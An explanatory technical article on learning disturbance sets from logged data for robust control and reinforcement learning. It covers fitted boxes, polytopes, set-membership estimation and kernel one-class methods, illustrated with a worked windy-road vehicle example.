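# Learning disturbance sets from data for robust control and reinforcement learning

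## What is a disturbance set, and why learn one?

Robust control is the branch of control engineering for machines that must keep working under forces and errors nobody can predict exactly. It usually starts with a disturbance set, the collection of gusts, pushes, load changes and modelling errors that a controller has to withstand. Once the designer has fixed that set, they can often prove that the machine stays within its limits under every disturbance in it. Robust reinforcement learning applies the same idea to a program that learns how to act by trial and error, usually in simulation, and must later cope with conditions that differ from its training.

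Engineers commonly choose the set by hand, from experience plus a safety margin. *BRACE* (2026), a paper on safe robot navigation, notes that controllers with certified safety still typically assume fixed disturbance sets or fixed distributions, and that data collected during operation can make them less cautious. Learning a disturbance set replaces the hand-made guess with an estimate from recorded behaviour. The estimate should include the disturbances that happen and leave out those that never do, because guarding against them reduces performance. The safety proof then holds only to the extent that the estimate does.

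### State, input, policy and disturbance

The state x is the list of numbers that describes a system at one moment, such as a vehicle's position and speed. The control input u is what the controller decides, and the disturbance w is an input that the controller does not choose. Rawlings, Mayne and Diehl (2022), in the textbook *Model Predictive Control*, combine the three in one equation:

x⁺ = f(x, u, w)

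Here x⁺ is the state one time step later and f is the rule that produces it. A controller, which reinforcement learning researchers call a policy, is a rule for choosing u once x is known.

Disturbances are the reason to use a feedback policy instead of a fixed list of actions. Rawlings and colleagues show this on the system x⁺ = x + u + w, where w can be anywhere between −1 and 1. They compare a fixed sequence of three actions with a feedback policy that produces the same actions when w is zero. Under the two extreme disturbance sequences, the end states are 6 apart with the fixed sequence and 3.4 apart with feedback. As the number of steps N increases, the gap grows as 2N with the fixed sequence but settles near 3.24 with feedback.

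The disturbance set W contains every value of w that the designer wants the controller to withstand. A state-dependent disturbance set is a rule W(x) that gives a different set at each state. *State-dependent dynamic tube MPC* (Surma and Jamshidnejad, 2024) gives the example of uneven terrain, which pushes a robot off course by an amount that depends on its position.

The designer chooses W, and the actual disturbances may fall outside it. The support, by contrast, is a property of the disturbance itself, the smallest closed set that contains w with probability one. *Learning-based Homothetic Tube MPC* (Gao, Yan and colleagues, 2025) defines the "true" disturbance set as this support and treats it as unknown. A finite sample rarely includes points at the edge of the support. The support can also be unbounded, as it is for a Gaussian disturbance, and then no bounded W contains it.

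### A vehicle on a windy road

A small example makes these definitions concrete. A car follows a planned path, and its sideways position x, measured from the middle of the lane, is the planned offset z plus an error e. At each time step the steering halves the error and a gust adds to it:

e⁺ = 0.5e + w, with x = z + e and the requirement |x| ≤ 1

Gusts are uniform between −0.1 and 0.1 on a sheltered stretch of road and between −0.4 and 0.4 on a bridge. Position along the road, s, is also part of the car's full state, so the support is state-dependent, with W(s) equal to [−0.1, 0.1] on the sheltered stretch and [−0.4, 0.4] on the bridge. Real wind has no sharp limits, and one gust usually resembles the next. The example assumes sharp limits and independent gusts so that a reader can check every number by hand.

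If gusts of size b keep blowing in the same direction, the error approaches 2b, because 0.5 × 2b + b = 2b. The error can therefore approach 0.2 on the sheltered road and 0.8 on the bridge. A plan that is safe indefinitely must keep z within 0.8 of the middle on the road and within 0.2 on the bridge.

### Worst case and average case

A worst-case design minimises the cost under the most harmful disturbance sequence that W allows, and it requires the limits to hold for every allowed sequence. An average-case design minimises the expected cost, which needs a probability distribution over w. On the windy road the average gust is zero, so a design that enforced |x| ≤ 1 only on average would allow z = 1, and the car would be over the line about half the time. Rawlings and colleagues say that designers who work with probabilities more often require the limits to hold with a stated probability. They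 add that this is the only option if w is unbounded, because no controller can then satisfy the usual limits for all disturbance sequences.

One compromise between the two is the conditional value at risk, the average result over the worst fraction of cases. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) prefer it to the mean in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*. They object that optimising the mean assumes a known distribution over model parameters, and they expect many policies trained that way to fail in a different environment.

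Worst-case design does not account for how often a disturbance occurs. A gust of 0.4 that arrives once a year restricts the car's plan as much as one that arrives every minute. This is a problem when learning W from data, because the edge of the set affects the controller most and may also be where observations are scarcest.

### Weather, wrong models and attackers

Some disturbances come from the environment, which can include other people's decisions. Gao and colleagues simulate a platoon in which one vehicle follows another. The follower does not choose the leader's acceleration, so w includes it, along with the modelling errors and outside disturbances of both vehicles.

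Model error is physically different from an external disturbance, but the same symbol, w, can represent both. Rawlings and colleagues list model error separately, and note that the parameters of f may be uncertain or the model may omit fast dynamics. Pinto and colleagues argue that such errors can be treated as extra forces, so that unexpectedly high friction becomes a force at the contact points that opposes the motion. This is convenient because one set W then covers everything, but it can make a worst-case design more conservative than necessary. A wrong friction value gives the same error each time the robot repeats the same motion, whereas a worst-case design lets w jump from one extreme of W to the other at every step.

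Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, keep some of that regularity by treating the disturbance as an unknown but fixed function of the state and bounding it separately at each state. *Data-Driven Robust MPC for Unknown Nonlinear Systems via Set-Membership Learning* (2026) instead keeps the model error out of w. It uses noisy data to define a set of candidate system matrices (the coefficients of the model) and designs the controller for the whole set.

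Learning W is harder when an attacker chooses w to do damage, because past frequencies are a poor guide to someone who can look for a disturbance that the logs never contained. W then has to come from what the attacker is physically able to do, and data help only in estimating that. This case is easily confused with worst-case methods, which refer to an adversary even when nobody is attacking. Fisac and colleagues pose safety as a game against an optimally hostile disturbance, and Pinto and colleagues train a simulated opponent, but the designer sets the limits on both opponents. If those limits come from last year's gusts, beating the opponent is no evidence that the controller can withstand a saboteur.

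### Getting disturbance samples from logged data

Sensors seldom measure w directly. What a log usually contains is states and inputs, and from these an engineer can compute the residual: the observed next state minus the model's prediction with w set to zero. For the linear model x⁺ = Ax + Bu + w, where A and B are known matrices, the residual is

r = x⁺ − Ax − Bu

If the car's log shows an error of 0.10 followed by 0.13, the model predicts 0.05 for the second error, so the residual is 0.08. Fisac and colleagues do the equivalent in continuous time by subtracting the model's predicted rate of change from the measured one, then inverting the function through which the disturbance enters the dynamics.

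The residual equals w only if the sensors and the model are both perfect, and Gao and colleagues state perfect state measurement as an assumption. Suppose instead that the car's sensor reports e + v, where v is noise. The residual becomes

r = w + v⁺ − 0.5v

so noise from two successive measurements leaks into each sample. With noise of up to 0.05 either way, residuals on the sheltered road can range over ±0.175, although the gusts never exceed 0.1. Neighbouring residuals also share a noise term, so they are correlated even when the gusts are independent. This matters because Gao and colleagues, for example, derive their statistical guarantee for independent samples.

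Zero-centred noise of this kind mostly inflates the learned set, which reduces performance. A constant sensor offset is more dangerous. An offset of 0.1 shifts every residual by 0.05. A set fitted to the shifted data would run from −0.05 to 0.15 and exclude a quarter of the true gusts.

An engineer who knows how the sensor noise behaves can remove some of the contamination. *Time-Varying Kernel Density Deconvolution using Random Finite Set Theory* (2024) treats linear systems and writes the residual as the disturbance plus a known linear combination of two successive noise terms. When the model matrices and the noise density are known, deconvolution (undoing the blur that the noise adds to the distribution) gives an estimate of the disturbance's density. Fisac and colleagues take a simpler approach and include a Gaussian noise term when they fit their disturbance model.

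Model error also affects residuals, and a better sensor won't remove it. Suppose the true steering law is e⁺ = 0.6e + w, but the engineer's model uses 0.5 instead of 0.6. Every residual is then w + 0.1e. The extra term belongs in the sample because the disturbance is defined to include model error, but its size depends on the errors the car had while the log was running. In a log with errors no larger than 0.2, the term is at most 0.02. If a new controller lets the error reach 0.8, the term grows to 0.08. This is an example of policy-induced shift, the change in disturbances when a new controller visits states that the old one did not. *Generative Modeling of Residuals for Real-Time Risk-Sensitive Safety* (Cosner, Sadalski and colleagues, 2023) addresses the dependence on state by learning a separate distribution of residuals for each state, which helps at states the data cover.

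### How a guessed set fails

If a cautious engineer assumes gusts of up to 0.6 everywhere, the error could approach 1.2. No planned offset z can then guarantee |x| ≤ 1, so the robust design has no solution. A limit of 0.4 is correct for the bridge, but applying it everywhere also restricts z to ±0.2 on the sheltered road. If a parked van there requires a planned offset of 0.5, the controller finds no acceptable plan, even though the manoeuvre is safe.

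Gao and colleagues observed this in a platoon simulation using model predictive control, in which the controller plans several steps ahead, applies the first action and then plans again. From two starting states, the version built on a deliberately conservative set had no feasible plan, while a version that began with 30 disturbance samples and kept updating its set handled both. Surma and Jamshidnejad likewise report that, in simulated search-and-rescue scenarios, a learned state-dependent model stayed feasible in more cases than a fixed bound. Both results come from simulations, and the theory in the platoon study assumes samples from one unchanging distribution, so they show what learning can gain under favourable conditions. A similar problem arises when training in simulation, where Pinto and colleagues remark that an unreasonably strong adversary can always stop the learner from achieving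 its task.

A guess that is too small is harder to notice, because the design still succeeds. With W = [−0.1, 0.1] everywhere, the controller plans z = 0.8 on the bridge. Even if the car starts with zero error, any gust above 0.2 then carries it over the line, and one gust in four is that large. The proof behind the plan is valid, but it wrongly assumes that disturbances stay within W. Rawlings and colleagues give the same warning about their own methods, which are "robust only to the specified uncertainties".

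Fisac and colleagues demonstrated the failure on a real quadrotor. They assumed unmodelled vertical accelerations of up to 2 m/s² in either direction, which amply covered the model's error in ordinary flight. About 45 seconds into the flight, they switched on a fan near the ground. The airflow made the quadrotor work harder to stay level, which disturbed its vertical motion in a way the model did not include. It hit the ground repeatedly. In a second run, the controller also checked incoming data against the assumed set, and the quadrotor kept away from the fan.

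Learning the set beforehand would not have prevented those crashes, because data collected in calm air don't include the fan's effect. A set learned from too little data can also be wrong. In another flight by the same group, a set learned from the first 10 seconds of data was too permissive, and the online check had to hold the vehicle back until a set learned from 20 seconds of data replaced it.

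### Coverage and realism

Coverage and realism measure these two failures. Coverage is the probability that a new real disturbance falls inside the learned set. Realism is how much of the set consists of disturbances that can occur. For the car, it can be computed simply as the share of the set's length that lies within the support.

| Assumed gusts | Stretch | Coverage | Realism | Planned offsets the design accepts |
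|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.1 | Sheltered | 100% | 100% | ±0.8 |
| ±0.4 | Sheltered | 100% | 25% | ±0.2 |
| ±0.1 | Bridge | 25% | 100% | ±0.8, unsafe |
| ±0.36 | Bridge | 90% | 100% | ±0.28, not fully safe |
| ±0.4 | Bridge | 100% | 100% | ±0.2 |
| ±0.6 | Bridge | 100% | 67% | None |

Neither coverage nor realism is enough alone, because a set containing every conceivable gust has perfect coverage but is useless, and a set containing only the zero gust is perfectly realistic but gives no protection. Coverage also depends on where the new disturbance comes from. If the car spends 90% of its time steps on the sheltered road, the fixed set ±0.1 covers 92.5% of all the gusts it meets, but 75% of the gusts on the bridge fall outside the set.

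## How is a simple shape fitted around observed disturbances?

The most direct way to learn W is to choose a family of shapes and take the smallest member that contains every disturbance in the log. For the car on the windy road, that is the interval from the most leftward gust to the most rightward one. When a disturbance has several components, as most do, the choice of shape determines how much empty space the set includes and how much data is required to fit it.

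### Boxes, ellipsoids, hulls and scaled polytopes

A box is fitted using only the smallest and largest observed value of each component, so it does not capture any relation between the components. For example, a crosswind that pushes a car to the left may always turn it left as well, but a box around such data also contains gusts that push left and turn right, which never occur.

An ellipsoid can tilt to follow a relation between disturbance components. Finding the smallest-volume ellipsoid that contains the observed disturbances is a convex optimisation problem, which standard software solves reliably. An ellipsoid fits badly when each component has its own hard limit, because such limits form a box. For example, the smallest ellipse around a square has 57% more area than the square.

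The convex hull is the smallest convex set that contains the samples. Its description can grow with every new sample, and in higher dimensions the number of faces can grow much faster than the number of samples. In four dimensions, the hull of 336 points can have up to 55,944 faces, although real data usually produce far fewer. The hull can also miss many future disturbances. If a robot receives pushes of one fixed strength from random directions, the samples lie on a circle and their hull is a polygon inside it. The next push will almost certainly fall outside the polygon, however many samples the engineer has collected.

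A scaled polytope is a bounded set with flat faces whose directions the engineer fixes in advance. The data then determine how far out each face sits. The number of faces stays the same as data accumulate, but the chosen directions limit how closely the polytope can fit the disturbances.

| Shape | Numbers that describe it in n dimensions | n = 2 | n = 10 | Grows with more data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
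| Box | 2n | 4 | 20 | No |
| Ellipsoid | n(n + 3)/2 | 5 | 65 | No |
| Polytope with n_v fixed face directions | n_v | n_v | n_v | No |
| Convex hull of 336 samples | up to 336n | up to 672 | up to 3,360 | Yes |

### Shrinking a known outer polytope

Gao and colleagues use the scaled polytope. They assume the engineer already knows a cautious outer set that contains every possible disturbance, and they shrink this set around the samples.

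1. Write the outer set as {w : Vw ≤ 1}, where each of the n_v rows of the matrix V describes one face.
2. Give each face i its own factor θ_i between 0 and 1, which pulls that face towards the origin.
3. Shift the shrunken set by a vector y, so that it becomes {w : Vw ≤ θ + Vy}.
4. Require every sample to satisfy these inequalities.
5. Introduce one more number ρ between 0 and 1, and require θ_i ≤ ρ for every face and Vy ≤ 1 − ρ. Together these give θ + Vy ≤ 1, so the learned set stays inside the outer set.
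6. Choose θ, y and ρ to make θ_1 + … + θ_{n_v} + ρ as small as possible.

The sum in the last step is a substitute for the polytope's volume, which is generally intractable to compute exactly. Gao and colleagues first write the shift as (1 − ρ)v, a product of two unknowns. Replacing that product with a single unknown, y, makes every expression linear and gives a linear program, which computers can solve quickly even with many variables.

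In the bridge example, suppose the engineer starts from ±0.6 and has logged gusts ranging from −0.30 to 0.38. The program returns θ = 0.567 for both faces and a shift of 0.04. The learned set is 0.04 ± 0.34, which is exactly the range of the logged gusts.

In two dimensions, giving each face its own factor can make the learned set smaller. *Learning-based Rigid Tube Model Predictive Control* (2023) describes an earlier version of the method, which shrinks the whole outer set by a single factor. If the outer set is a square that runs from −1 to 1 in both directions, and the samples span ±0.8 in one direction and ±0.2 in the other, the smallest set that a single factor allows is a square of side 1.6. With separate factors, the learned set is a rectangle of 1.6 by 0.4, which has a quarter of the area.

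Only the sample that reaches furthest towards each face affects the answer, so a long log reduces to n_v numbers. If a sample lies outside the outer set, the program has no solution. This shows that the outer set was wrong, but only after such a disturbance has occurred.

### How many samples the fit needs

A set that contains all observed disturbances may still miss the next one. The scenario approach, which fits a set or a decision to sampled cases, calculates an upper bound on the probability of a miss from the number of samples that determine the fit.

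Suppose the engineer fits a set to N independent gusts and then one more arrives. The new gust can fall outside the set only if removing it from a fit to all N + 1 gusts would change the result. In a linear program with d variables, this is true of at most d gusts. Each of the N + 1 gusts is equally likely to have arrived last, so the chance that the new one falls outside the set is at most d/(N + 1). The program of Gao and colleagues has n_x + n_v + 1 variables, where n_x is the number of components in the state and the disturbance, and n_v is the number of faces of the set. With two components and four faces, the program has seven variables, so for 336 gusts the chance is at most 7/337, or about 2%.

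This is an average over all the logs that the engineer might have collected, and one particular log may be unluckier than most. Gao and colleagues therefore use a stronger bound with two tolerances. The missed probability ε is the chance that a new disturbance falls outside the learned set, and δ is the chance that the log is so unrepresentative that the set misses more than ε. They require

N ≥ (1/ε) · (e/(e − 1)) · (n_x + n_v + ln(1/δ))

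where e ≈ 2.718 is the base of natural logarithms. For n_x = 2, n_v = 4, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, this gives 20 × 1.582 × (2 + 4 + 4.605) = 335.5, so the engineer needs 336 samples.

Greater confidence requires relatively few extra samples. Reducing δ from 1% to 0.01% raises the requirement only to 482 samples, whereas reducing ε from 5% to 0.5% raises it to 3,356. A more flexible shape also needs more data, about 32 samples for each additional face at ε = 0.05. The bound in *Learning-based Rigid Tube Model Predictive Control* omits n_v because that method fits one factor for all faces, and it requires only 209 samples in the same case. An engineer with little data may therefore prefer the cruder shape.

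For their platoon simulation, Gao and colleagues report ε values of 0.1739, 0.0174 and 0.0017 for 100, 1,000 and 10,000 samples, with δ = 0.05, which match an outer set with six faces. The same formula gives ε = 0.58 for the 30 samples in their earlier comparison with the conservative controller, so the theory barely supports that comparison. In the three larger cases, the controller found a feasible plan throughout all 100 runs. The bound may be cautious, but the runs do not measure coverage, because a controller can often handle a disturbance outside its set.

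Even a valid bound can be mistaken for a stronger guarantee, because ε applies to each time step separately. If the set misses 5% of independent gusts, the chance of at least one miss in 20 steps is 64%.

The bound also relies on independent samples from one unchanging distribution, known A and B, and exact state measurement. Successive gusts are alike, so 336 consecutive samples taken at ten per second, about half a minute of one afternoon's wind, contain much less information than 336 independent samples would.

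After the initial fit, Gao and colleagues update the set at every time step, requiring the new set to contain the old one and the latest disturbance. The set can only grow, which preserves the coverage bound and simplifies the constraints of the controller that uses it. But one faulty sensor reading, if it falls inside the outer set, permanently enlarges the learned set.

### Containing the whole support

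A set that misses at most 5% of the probability may still leave out some gusts that can occur. A finite log rarely includes the most extreme gusts possible, so a designer who wants the safety proof to hold for every possible gust must extend the set beyond the data, and the data alone do not determine how far.

Bujarbaruah, Shetty and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Robustness with Bounded Failure*, conclude that observed samples alone cannot guarantee any failure probability. In their example, two distributions fit the four samples −1, 0.5, 1 and −0.2 equally well. Both place 80% of their probability evenly between −1 and 1, but one spreads the rest out to ±2 and the other out to ±11. To miss at most 10% of disturbances, a set centred on zero must reach ±1.5 under the first distribution and ±6 under the second.

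That claim holds for four samples but not in general. At most two samples determine the range, so by the counting argument above, the range of 19 independent samples misses at most 2/20, or 10%, of any distribution on average. Without a further assumption, no number of samples is enough to find the edge of the support, because a thinner tail could always extend further.

Bujarbaruah and colleagues therefore assume that the engineer knows the family to which the distribution belongs, but not its parameters. They define a confidence support as a set, computed from the samples, that contains the entire support with probability at least 1 − α. Suppose each of the d components of w is uniform between −θ and θ, with its own unknown θ, and that the largest magnitude among T samples of one component is m. Their interval for that component is

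± m / (α/d)^(1/T)

All T samples have magnitude below cθ with probability c^T. If c is chosen so that c^T = α/d, then m is at least cθ with probability 1 − α/d, so m/c is an upper limit for θ with that probability. Splitting α equally among the d components keeps the total chance of error below α.

The bridge has one component, so if the largest of 30 gusts is 0.38 and α is 0.05, the formula multiplies 0.38 by 1.105 and gives ±0.42, which contains the true range of ±0.4. The factor is 1.35 with 10 samples and 1.01 with 300. If the interval contains the support, it contains every later gust, so the risk does not build up from step to step as it does with an interval that misses 5% of the probability. The wider interval restricts the bridge design only slightly. The design must now allow for an error approaching 0.84, so the planned offset must stay within 0.16 of the middle instead of 0.2.

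Bujarbaruah and colleagues tested the method in simulation on a two-state system that repeats a 20-step task 30 times, refitting the set after each repetition. With uniform disturbances and α = 0.05, new disturbances fell outside their sets 94% less often than outside the convex hull, averaged over the repetitions. Using these sets raised the average cost over the first five repetitions by at most 13% compared with a controller given the disturbances' support. Afterwards, the cost was within 0.5% of that controller's.

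The simulated disturbances belonged to the assumed family, which is the hardest condition for an engineer to check. If the car's log mixes the two stretches of road, and each gust has a 10% chance of coming from the bridge, the gusts as a whole are not uniform. With 30 samples and α = 0.05, the set given by the formula should contain the full ±0.4 range in 95% of logs, but here it does so in only about 25%. Bujarbaruah and colleagues do not need an outer set, but they assume independent samples, known A and B, and disturbances that the engineer can recover exactly after each repetition.

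### When the model is uncertain too

An engineer who does not know A and B cannot compute the residuals that these methods fit. Set-membership estimation reverses the problem. It starts from a bound on the disturbance and keeps every model that can explain the log without exceeding it. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Learning the Uncertainty Sets of Linear Control Systems via Set Membership*, write the surviving models as

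Θ_T = {θ : x_{t+1} − θz_t ∈ W for every t from 0 to T − 1}

where θ contains the entries of A and B, and z_t is the state and input at time t.

Let a be the unknown steering factor for the car on the sheltered road, so that e⁺ = ae + w with |w| ≤ 0.1. The log contains three transitions.

| Error before | Error after | Values of a that fit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.30 to 2.30 |
| 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.425 to 0.925 |
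| −0.50 | −0.16 | 0.12 to 0.52 |

Only values between 0.425 and 0.52 fit all three, and the true value of 0.5 is among them. This conclusion requires a correct bound on w but no statistics. Larger errors give more information about a, and a car that never left the middle of the lane would give none. Li and colleagues therefore require data that cover every direction of state and input, which an engineer can arrange by adding small random inputs.

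If the assumed bound is too small, the data may rule out the true model. With |w| ≤ 0.05, no value of a fits all three transitions, which exposes the mistake. A bound that is too large is harder to notice. If the assumed bound is 0.15, the true bound is 0.1, and errors are no larger than 0.5, an uncertainty of ±0.1 in a remains no matter how much data is collected. Li and colleagues prove that, for linear systems, the remaining uncertainty is proportional to how far the assumed bound exceeds the true one.

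They also learn the bound and the model together, by finding the smallest bound for which some model explains all the data. For the three transitions, this bound is 0.082, with a = 0.483. The estimate can never exceed the true limit, so they add a margin that shrinks as data accumulate. The size of the margin depends partly on how often the disturbance comes close to its limits, which the engineer would have to assume.

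The main advantage of set-membership estimation is how quickly it reduces uncertainty as data accumulate. When a tight bound is known and the disturbances are independent and often approach their limits, Li and colleagues show that the uncertainty in the model shrinks roughly as 1/T, where T is the number of observations. With least squares, the usual way to fit a model, it shrinks as 1/√T. Ten times more data therefore divides the uncertainty by about 10 instead of 3. The rates differ because the most extreme of T uniform samples lies about 1/T from the edge, while the error of an average falls only as 1/√T. In simulations of a linearised Boeing 747, the set-membership estimates were smaller than the 90% confidence regions from least squares, even when the bound had to be learned. However, the number of constraints grows with T, and approximations that are faster to compute have no proven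 convergence rate.

This speed depends on the shape of the support. *Non-asymptotic Analysis of Set Membership Estimation for Linear Systems* (Xu and Li, 2024) extends the analysis from cubes to any convex support. The rate is roughly 1/T for uniform disturbances on a polytope, but only T^(−2/(n+1)) for a ball in n dimensions, because little of a ball's volume lies near any one point on its surface. In three dimensions, the ball's rate is no faster than that of least squares. If the ball is enclosed in a looser box instead, set-membership estimation may fail to converge.

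For unbounded disturbances, *Beyond Bounded Noise* (Brändle, Chatzikiriakos and colleagues, 2026) replaces the limit on each disturbance with a limit on their sample covariance, which measures their overall spread and the relations between components. The resulting set of models contains the true one with a chosen probability. The guaranteed rate is slow, with the distance from the least-squares estimate shrinking at least as fast as N^(−1/4). The set may never narrow to one model if the engineer overestimates the covariance, and it eventually becomes empty if the engineer underestimates it, as it did for the car.

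*Finite Sample Identification of Analytic Nonlinear Systems* (Musavi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) extends the convergence results to nonlinear systems in which the unknown parameters multiply known functions. Random inputs explore these systems well enough when the functions are real-analytic, meaning that a power series represents them near every point, as with polynomials and sines. The paper's examples include a pendulum and a drone of unknown mass. It also constructs systems with smooth but non-analytic functions for which random inputs may not be enough. The theory still requires bounded, independent disturbances and a stable system.

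When several models remain possible, the disturbance set can include the resulting model error. If the car's controller uses a = 0.4725, the middle of the surviving range, a can be wrong by up to 0.0475. The effective disturbance is then at most 0.1 + 0.0475|e|, where e is the error. This bound is 0.11 when the error is 0.2 and 0.138 when it is 0.8, so the disturbance set depends on the state even when the limits on the gusts do not.

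## How do one-class methods learn a set of any shape?

An engineer who fits a box or a polytope chooses the general shape of W before seeing the data and accepts any empty space that shape encloses. A one-class method learns the boundary of normal data from normal examples alone, so the data can also determine the shape. This suits disturbance logs, which contain no examples of impossible gusts.

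Support vector data description, also called support vector clustering, uses a function φ to map the samples into a feature space, then encloses them in a sphere. This sphere can correspond to a complicated shape in the original disturbance space.

Suppose a log contains only two gusts, −1 and 1, and φ(w) = (w, 2w²). The gusts become the points (−1, 2) and (1, 2), and the smallest circle around them has its centre at (0, 2) and a radius of 1. A gust w maps inside the circle if w² + (2w² − 2)² ≤ 1, that is, when |w| is between about 0.87 and 1. The learned set is therefore two separate intervals. It excludes the calm air between them, which any single interval containing both gusts would include.

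### The smallest sphere in feature space

Shang and You (2018), in *A Data-Driven Robust Optimization Approach to Scenario-Based Stochastic Model Predictive Control*, use this method to learn disturbance sets for a controller. Given N samples, they look for the centre c and radius R that minimise

R² + (1/(Nν)) · Σ ξ_i, subject to ‖φ(w_i) − c‖² ≤ R² + ξ_i and ξ_i ≥ 0

The slack variable ξ_i is zero if sample i is inside the sphere and positive if it is outside. The engineer chooses ν, a number between 0 and 1, which sets the penalty for leaving samples out. A small ν makes the penalty high, so the sphere contains nearly all the samples.

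It is easier to solve an equivalent problem, the dual, which has one unknown weight α_i for each sample. The weights are Lagrange multipliers, which measure how strongly each sample's inequality affects the solution. Setting the derivatives of the Lagrangian to zero gives three conditions:

- The weights add up to 1.
- The centre is the weighted average of the samples in feature space, c = Σ α_i φ(w_i).
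- No weight exceeds 1/(Nν).

Substituting these conditions removes c, R and ξ. What remains is to choose the weights, within their limits, that maximise

Σ α_i K(w_i, w_i) − Σ Σ α_i α_j K(w_i, w_j)

Here K(w, v) is the kernel, the inner product of φ(w) and φ(v). In the two-gust example it is wv + 4w²v². The dual is a convex quadratic program in which φ appears only through K, so the engineer can choose a kernel without computing φ, even if the feature space has infinitely many dimensions.

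The learned set contains every disturbance that φ moves into the sphere:

W = {w : K(w, w) − 2 Σ α_i K(w, w_i) + Σ Σ α_i α_j K(w_i, w_j) ≤ R²}

Samples with zero weight drop out of this formula. The others are the support vectors, and they alone determine the set.

The one-class support vector machine instead finds a flat surface in feature space that separates the samples from the origin by the widest margin. Its dual has the same limits on the weights but contains only the double sum. The weights add up to 1, so if K(w, w) is the same for every w, the single sum in the sphere's dual is constant and the two methods give the same set. Shang and You use the two names interchangeably, which is correct for the kernels they discuss but not for all kernels.

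### What ν controls

A sample's weight depends on where it lies relative to the sphere.

| Position of sample | Weight α_i | Weight if N = 200 and ν = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Inside | 0 | 0 |
| On the surface | between 0 and 1/(Nν) | between 0 and 0.1 |
| Outside | 1/(Nν) | 0.1 |

With 200 samples and ν = 0.05, each sample outside the sphere has a weight of 0.1. The weights add up to 1, so at most 10 samples can be outside. No support vector can have a weight above 0.1, so there must be at least 10 support vectors. In general, ν is an upper bound on the fraction of samples outside the sphere and a lower bound on the fraction that are support vectors.

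If about 2% of the log is suspect, the engineer can set ν a little above 0.02 so that the sphere can exclude those samples. The tightest box or polytope around all the data has to include them.

### Choosing a kernel that keeps the worst case easy

A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, K(w, v) = exp(−‖w − v‖²/2σ²). It places a smooth bump on each support vector, and W contains every disturbance where the weighted sum of the bumps reaches a threshold. With a small width σ, the boundary can follow almost any shape. For two samples at −0.3 and 0.3 and σ = 0.1, the two bumps add up to 1.00 at each sample but only 0.02 halfway between them, so the set splits into two separate pieces.

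This flexibility makes the set harder for a controller to use. For each safety limit, the controller must find the disturbance in W that pushes the system furthest towards that limit, which means maximising a linear function a·w over W. If W consists of separate regions, a solver may stop at the maximum in one region even though a·w is larger in another. Shang and You reject the Gaussian kernel because it makes robust problems hard to solve and may rule out an exact reformulation.

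They use the weighted generalized intersection kernel instead, which Shang, Huang and You had designed for robust optimisation in 2017:

K(w, v) = L − ‖Q(w − v)‖₁

The symbol ‖·‖₁ means the sum of the absolute values of the components. The matrix Q rescales the disturbances, and is typically the inverse square root of their covariance matrix, which accounts for correlations between components. L is a sufficiently large constant. It cancels out of the set's formula because the weights add up to 1, which leaves

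W = {w : Σ α_i ‖Q(w − w_i)‖₁ ≤ θ}

where θ is the value of the sum at a support vector on the surface. The sum is a convex function made of flat pieces, so W is a polytope. Auxiliary variables that bound the absolute values turn its definition into linear inequalities, and the search for the worst disturbance becomes a linear program. By duality, a requirement that must hold for every w in W becomes a finite list of linear constraints. Each support vector adds two vectors of unknowns to that list, so a larger ν generally makes the controller's problem bigger.

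For the car on the bridge, the set can be worked out by hand. The disturbance has one component, so this kernel puts the weight on the lowest and highest samples. With 200 distinct gusts and ν = 0.05, the five lowest and five highest have a weight of 0.1 each, and W runs from the fifth-lowest gust to the fifth-highest. Eight gusts fall outside W, which is within the limit of 10.

The polytope is always convex, so it includes any gap between two clusters of disturbances. Unlike a box, it can tilt and be lopsided, and the engineer doesn't have to choose the directions of its faces.

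### Recalibrating the radius

Choosing ν = 0.05 guarantees that the set contains at least 95% of the samples used to fit it, but guarantees nothing about the next disturbance. If gusts are independent, the interval from the fifth-lowest to the fifth-highest gust in a log of 200 covers 95% of new gusts on average, but in about 45% of such logs it covers less.

With more components, the shortfall can be larger. If the kernel and the penalty stay fixed, removing a sample with zero weight doesn't change the fit. By the counting argument used for simple shapes, the average chance that a new disturbance falls outside the set is at most the expected fraction of support vectors. ν is only a lower bound on that fraction, so it doesn't give an upper bound on the chance that a new disturbance falls outside.

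Shang and You solve this problem by splitting the data. They fit the weights to training samples, which gives the function f(w) = Σ α_i ‖Q(w − w_i)‖₁. They then compute f for separate calibration samples and replace θ with the largest value. This changes only the size of the set, not the shape of f.

The proof takes two lines. Let q be the level that f exceeds with probability ε for a new disturbance. The new θ is below q only if all M calibration samples are below q, which has probability (1 − ε)^M. To keep this probability at or below β, the engineer needs

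M ≥ ln β / ln(1 − ε)

For ε = β = 0.05, this gives 59 samples, whatever the number of components. With β = 0.01 it gives 90, whereas the bound of Gao and colleagues required 336 for a four-faced polytope in two dimensions at the same tolerances. The comparison slightly favors recalibration, because the 90 samples don't include the training samples. No formula gives the number of training samples needed. The coverage guarantee holds even with very few, but the set may then be badly shaped and much too large.

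In an example with two correlated Gaussian components, Shang and You used 153 samples, 94 for training and 59 for calibration, and recalibration raised θ from 4.11 to 4.27. A box with the same guarantee also needed 153 samples, and its corners contained large regions without data.

They also repeated the whole procedure 5,000 times and checked each set on 20,000 new samples. The calibrated sets missed more than 5% of disturbances in 4.9% of runs, almost exactly the permitted rate, compared with 1.3% of runs for the boxes. On average, though, the calibrated sets missed 1.7% of disturbances and the boxes missed 2.6%. The calibrated sets' coverage varied more from one log to the next because a single calibration sample determines their size.

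That dependence on one sample also means that a single faulty reading among the calibration samples can inflate the set, even though ν can be used to exclude faulty readings during training. Conformal calibration, explained in a later section, can tolerate a chosen number of extreme values.

### Kernel sets in predictive control

Shang and You learn a set for the whole sequence of disturbances over the controller's planning horizon. If the logged wind never jumps between extremes at every step, this set can exclude sequences that do, which a set learned for single time steps cannot. However, the set has a higher dimension, and the calibration sequences must be independent of one another, though the disturbances within each sequence need not be.

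They tested the approach in simulation on two masses joined by a spring, with correlated, unbounded disturbances. The controller had to bring the masses to rest without exceeding a speed limit, and ε and β were both 0.05. They compared it with a controller that uses a box and with the classic scenario method, which imposes the limits separately for each sampled sequence. With a horizon of seven steps, they report:

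| Method | Samples | Average cost | Average computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic scenario method | 740 | 4.32 | 10.3 s |
| Box | 410 | 5.31 | 0.6 s |
| Kernel polytope | 300 + 59 | 3.94 | 2.0 s |

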